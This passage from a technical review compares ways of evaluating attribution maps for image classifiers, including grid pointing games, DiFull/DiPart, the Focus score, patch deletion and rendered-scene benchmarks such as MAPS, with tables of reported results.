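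Rao and colleagues describe a real case in which two breeds of dog appeared in opposite corners of an image. The features of one dog affected the score for the other, so an attribution method that highlighted the "wrong" dog could be correct.

### Cutting the connections

Rao and colleagues changed the network to rule out such effects. Normally, the convolutional layers process the whole grid, and the network combines the results from all positions into one score per class. In DiFull, short for "fully disconnect", they pass each tile's photograph through these layers separately and compute class scores for each tile. A pixel in one tile then cannot affect another tile's scores, so any attribution it receives for them must be wrong.

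DiPart disconnects the tiles only partly. The layers process the whole grid together, but each tile's scores use only the positions corresponding to that tile, so a unit near the border can still respond to pixels on the other side. DiPart is closer to an ordinary network than DiFull is, but the two gave very similar results.

In both tests, the top-left and bottom-right photographs belong to the same class. A method that marks everything resembling the class will mark both, even though only one can affect the score in question.

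| Method, at the layer where people usually apply it | Grid pointing game | DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Close to a uniform map | Nearly perfect |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | High | Nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | High | Lower, because it marks both copies of the class |
| RISE | Poor | Poor |

The LRP results come from a later version of the study, in which Rao and colleagues extended the comparison to seven convolutional networks and found similar trends.

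Grad-CAM's error on DiFull comes from averaging the gradient over all positions. Suppose a feature map for dog ears has an activation of 4 in both dog tiles and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the score is 1 throughout the top-left tile and 0 in the others, so its average is 0.25. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by 0.25 and gives the two dogs equal attribution, although only the top-left dog can affect the score. Multiplying each activation by the gradient at its own position would give all the attribution to the top-left dog.

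Gradient methods pass DiFull automatically, because if a pixel has no connection to a score, its derivative is exactly zero. Their near-perfect scores are therefore less impressive than they look. LRP has no such guarantee in general. Rao and colleagues point out that one could build a network that computes the same function but lets relevance flow into disconnected tiles.

### Why the same method can score high or low

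Part of Grad-CAM's advantage on the ordinary grid arises because its explanation covers only part of the network. It starts from the last convolutional layer, while Integrated Gradients usually explains the whole network down to the pixels. When Rao and colleagues also applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to the last layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM.

The score also depends on how negative attribution is treated. Suppose the pixel attributions alternate between 5 and −3 in the correct tile, and between 4 and −4 in the other three. If negative values are set to zero, the correct tile averages 2.5 per pixel and each of the others averages 2, so the map scores $2.5/8.5\approx0.29$, just above the 0.25 of a uniform map. Averaging neighbouring pixels first gives the correct tile a value of 1 and the others 0, so the score is 1.00.

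Rao and colleagues found a similar effect when they smoothed real maps. On VGG11, a convolutional network, heavily smoothed Integrated Gradients maps scored higher than Grad-CAM. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores on individual images rose from 0.34 to 0.80. On ResNet-18, smoothing also helped Integrated Gradients but not gradient times input. A near-random score on the grid may therefore reflect how the tester processed the map rather than a lack of information in it.

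LRP may have benefited from the same choice. Rao and colleagues suggest that it scored well partly because the version they used favours positive contributions, and the test counts only those. LRP's results changed considerably with other propagation rules.

### The Focus score

Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, devised a closely related test. Each mosaic has four photographs, two from the class to be explained and two from other classes, in random positions. If $R_c$ is the total positive attribution for class $c$ in a region, the Focus score is

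$$F=\frac{R_c(\text{image}_1)+R_c(\text{image}_2)}{R_c(\text{mosaic})},$$

where images 1 and 2 belong to class $c$. A uniform map scores 0.5. The next table gives the averages for ResNet-18 on four datasets.

| Method | Cats and dogs | Artworks by medium | Indoor scenes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| LRP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 0.97 | 0.79 | – | – |
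| Grad-CAM++ | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Two of these datasets cannot be used for an object-based test because labels such as "kindergarten" or "oil on canvas" describe the whole picture, which leaves no object to outline. The mosaic requires only the label of each photograph.

The score also depends on the network, as it should. Grad-CAM averaged 0.94 on a trained VGG16 and 0.49 on one with random weights. Its lead over LRP also varied with the network. On indoor scenes with VGG16, Grad-CAM scored 0.82 and LRP 0.60, but the two were level on ResNet-18.

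Arias-Duart and colleagues also use low scores to find out what a network has learned. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, the map for "peacock" marked the round scale on an iguana's cheek, which resembles the eye-spots on a peacock's feathers. The score was 0.49, against 0.82 for a mosaic in which the scale was hardly visible. If the network responded to the scale, the map was right and the low score should not count against the method. Arias-Duart and colleagues accept that the score underestimates a method's reliability in such cases. But distinguishing a network's mistake from a method's mistake requires separate evidence, such as the effect of covering the scale.

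*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) extends the Focus score to include negative attribution, which it counts as correct on photographs of other classes. This uses information that the original score discards, but it adds the assumption that no part of the target photograph is real evidence against its own class, which may be false.

### Deleting patches from photographs

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, adapted the removal test of FunnyBirds to ImageNet. They divided each photograph into patches, deleted one patch at a time and recorded how much the class score dropped. They computed the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch. A patch of grass counts as important if deleting it lowers the score for "cow", so the test needs neither an outline of the object nor a clean background.

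To make the deletions familiar to the network, they train it further on photographs, half of which have one random patch missing. The choice of patch does not depend on the picture, so the holes cannot reveal the class the way an object-shaped hole would. For ResNet-50, the extra training raised accuracy from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent on intact photographs and from 41.9 to 54.0 per cent on photographs with the most damaging patches deleted.

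Hesse and colleagues compared 23 attribution methods and found that signed values often did better than absolute values. This fits the grid results, where discarding signs can hide what a map contains.

The photographic tests differ in what they treat as correct:

| Test | What it solves | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Grid pointing game and Focus | A photograph's own background counts as correct | Where attribution falls within the tile, and whether other tiles contain real evidence |
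| DiFull | Other tiles certainly cannot affect the score | Where attribution falls within the tile |
| DiPart | The same, except near the borders, in a more ordinary network | Where attribution falls within the tile |
| Patch deletion | The network's response determines which parts of the background matter | Differences within a patch, and patches that matter only in combination |

For the original question, the most serious gap is that the grid pointing game, DiFull and Focus don't check where attribution falls inside a tile. If a network recognizes cows by the grass, a map that marks only the cow is wrong but still gets a perfect score on all three. Patch deletion can detect this error but, like the FunnyBirds removal test, it can miss evidence that is duplicated elsewhere in the picture.

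### From one dataset to another

Before asking whether results carry over from shapes to photographs, it helps to know whether they carry over between ordinary datasets. Gevaert and colleagues ran many attribution metrics on eight of them:

- **Small greyscale images:** MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing)
- **Small colour images:** CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers)
- **Larger photographs:** ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365

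None of these datasets has a known correct map, so the metrics mostly measure the effect of altering pixels. Gevaert and colleagues do not give a single figure for agreement between datasets, but a comparison of two related methods shows that their ranking can reverse. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60 to 80 per cent of the images for most metrics. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller, and on MNIST DeepLIFT did better on most images for almost every metric. With 256 images per dataset, a share of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the reversal.

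Results also differed between MNIST and FashionMNIST, even though the images were the same size and the networks had the same design. Most methods clearly beat random maps on MNIST. On FashionMNIST, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and the methods related to Grad-CAM did much worse than the rest.

In the test that randomizes the network's weights, the gradient and Integrated Gradients passed on all eight datasets, while Guided Backpropagation failed on all of them. XRAI, a method that scores whole regions, passed on MNIST but failed on other datasets. Results were fairly similar across the three datasets of larger photographs.

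Some of the disagreement may have causes other than the datasets. Gevaert and colleagues found that most metrics rank the methods inconsistently even from image to image within one dataset. They also used different networks for small and large images, so a difference between MNIST and ImageNet could come from either the images or the network. They advise testing methods on the data and network one intends to use.

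*Playing the network backward* (2026) found partial agreement between results on two sets of photographs. It tuned its own attribution method on ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines, then applied it unchanged to Pascal VOC. The method's localization score there was 0.459, against 0.413 for the best competing method, even though the competing methods had been retuned on Pascal VOC. Other methods did better on other metrics.

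### Rendered scenes

Computer rendering offers a middle way, with realistic objects whose surroundings the researcher controls. Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, collected 2,618 photorealistic 3D models from 560 ImageNet classes. Their program can render each one with any setting of nine factors:

| Part of the scene | Factors |
|---|---|
| Background | Hue, saturation |
| Camera | Horizontal angle, elevation, distance, roll |
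| Light | Horizontal angle, elevation, power |

Because the classes match ImageNet's, researchers can test networks trained on photographs without retraining them. Galella and colleagues checked that each object was recognizable by searching for a view that at least one of three networks classified correctly. They found one for all but five objects, mostly long ones such as trains, and placing the camera closer solved the problem for those.

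They then rendered 5,000 random views of each object in 100 classes and tested 20 networks. For each view with settings $\theta$, they computed how far the correct class $c$ was ahead of its strongest rival,

$$y_c(\theta)=z_c(\theta)-\max_{i\neq c}z_i(\theta),$$

where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$, and fitted a regression to predict this lead from the nine factors. Camera distance had the largest effect, but background saturation also mattered considerably. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, yet they differed markedly in their sensitivity to background saturation.

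This analysis attributes a network's behaviour to scene factors, not to pixels, and Galella and colleagues did not evaluate attribution maps. Anyone evaluating maps on these images could not simply treat the object's outline as the correct answer. Background colour is unrelated to class in the rendered images, but the networks learned from photographs in which the two may be correlated. A map that marks a plain blue background could therefore be correct. Rendering lets one check this by changing only the background colour.

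MAPS does not yet control nearby objects, the ground or things that partly hide the object, so it cannot test whether a network uses a fence or a field to recognize a cow. It covers more than 80 per cent of ImageNet's classes of musical instruments, furniture and vehicles, but only about 13 per cent of its mammal classes. PUG:ImageNet, an earlier collection, has fewer classes (151) but also varies the objects' size and texture. It supplies finished images instead of a program for making new ones.

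### Comparing the rankings

Comparing published results gives a rough idea of how well results on synthetic images agree with results on real ones. Four methods appear in both CLEVR-XAI, where a question selects one object in a rendered scene, and the Focus experiments.

| Method | CLEVR-XAI, mass accuracy on target | Focus, ResNet-18 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.61 |
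| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.88 |

The rank correlation is 0.4, which means little with only four methods. Three keep the same order, while Grad-CAM moves from last place to nearly tied for first. The size of the correct region probably explains much of this shift, since the target in CLEVR-XAI is often tiny, while the two target photographs fill half of a Focus mosaic. The ranking also depends on settings, since Integrated Gradients scored only 0.27 on CLEVR-XAI with the black baseline used in the Focus experiments, which would have placed it below SmoothGrad.

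A direct comparison of synthetic images with real photographs would keep the method's settings, the network design and the score the same. SMERF, FunnyBirds and XAI-TRIS come close in their trials with photographic backgrounds, but the objects in those trials are still artificial.

Domeniconi and colleagues carry over the test rather than the ranking. They applied ARCC, the metric that agreed best with the masks of their synthetic shapes, to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the average scores for five of the ten methods, where higher is better. LayerCAM and ScoreCAM are relatives of Grad-CAM, computed here from an early layer.

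| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| DeepLift | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

DeepLift was the best of the ten attribution methods on VGG11 but among the worst on Swin-Tiny, a transformer. The ranking on photographs therefore changes with the network, so there is no single ranking for a synthetic test to match.

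This approach assumes that a metric which works on shapes also works on photographs. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their shapes lack the variety of natural scenes. Their results for RefineCAM, a technique that multiplies maps from several layers, are also harder to interpret because ARCC gives compact maps higher scores. RefineCAM raised the ARCC score of Grad-CAM++ on ResNet18 from 0.37 to 0.51, but multiplying values between 0 and 1 tends to make a map more compact, so some of the gain may come from compactness alone.

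Comparisons across networks can also bring back the background confound. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tests 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional networks and transformers, using the same 1,000 photographs for each. It measures localization against object masks, so if one network relies more on the background than the others, its maps will score lower even when they are correct.
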